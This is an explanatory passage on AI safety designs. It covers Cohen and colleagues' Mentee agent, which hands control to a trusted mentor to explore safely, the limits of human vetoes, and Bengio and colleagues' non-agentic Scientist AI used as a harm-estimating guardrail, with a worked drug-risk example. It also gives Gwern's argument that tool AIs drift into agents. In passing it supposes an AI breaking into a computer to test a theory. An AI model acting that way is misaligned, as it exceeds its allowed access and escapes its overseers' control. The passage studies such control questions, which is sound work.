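Cohen and colleagues propose a way to keep the benefits of exploration without letting the agent take the risks. Their agent, Mentee, usually chooses actions to earn reward. To explore, it lets a mentor, who might be a person, choose the action. The more information it expects to gain about the world and the mentor's behaviour, the more likely it is to hand over control.

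They proved that Mentee asks for help less and less often, and that it eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor if it doesn't look too far ahead. In a simple test environment where some mistakes were permanent, Mentee did better than its mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents.

The mentor doesn't have to be an expert, but must be someone who can be trusted not to cause the disaster the designers fear. Alternatively, the agent could explore while a person vetoes anything dangerous. Cohen and colleagues think this is better when the person can recognise danger in time. In complicated situations, though, people often avoid a harmful series of actions only because they would never think of it, and they might not see the harm if an AI proposed it.

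Mentee still acts to get reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes Scientist AI, which would try to understand the world without acting in it. One part would produce theories that could explain the available data, and another would answer questions by combining the theories' predictions, weighted by how probable each theory is.

Suppose someone asks whether a new drug is dangerous, and the system has three theories about how it works:

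| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of serious harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1% |
| B | 30% | 10% |
| C | 20% | 60% |

The answer is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 15.5%. Most of this comes from the least likely theory, which would have been left out if the system had reported only the most likely one. Bengio and colleagues want the system to speed up scientific research and to act as a guardrail for AI agents, by estimating the chance that a proposed action will cause harm and blocking the action if the chance is too high.

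If the design works as intended, Scientist AI could know a great deal without wanting to know more. It would have no reason to break into a computer to test a theory, because it wouldn't be trying to improve its own future knowledge. Orseau's agent, by contrast, acts only to learn from what it observes next.

A serious objection is that choosing what to observe is a large part of learning. An agent that can test half of the remaining parts at once can find one faulty part among 1,024 with ten yes-or-no tests. A system that has to wait while someone tests the parts one by one in random order would need about 512 on average. Gwern Branwen argued in an earlier essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), that developers will be under pressure to build systems that can act and choose their own data, because these will tend to learn faster and be more useful than systems that only answer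 questions.

People could ask Scientist AI which experiment would be most informative and then carry it out themselves. This would recover much of the lost efficiency, and a person would see each proposal first. But it would be slow, and a short program could send the system's answers straight to a laboratory robot and return the results. The combined system would then choose its actions for the information they bring, even if the predictor itself still has no goals.
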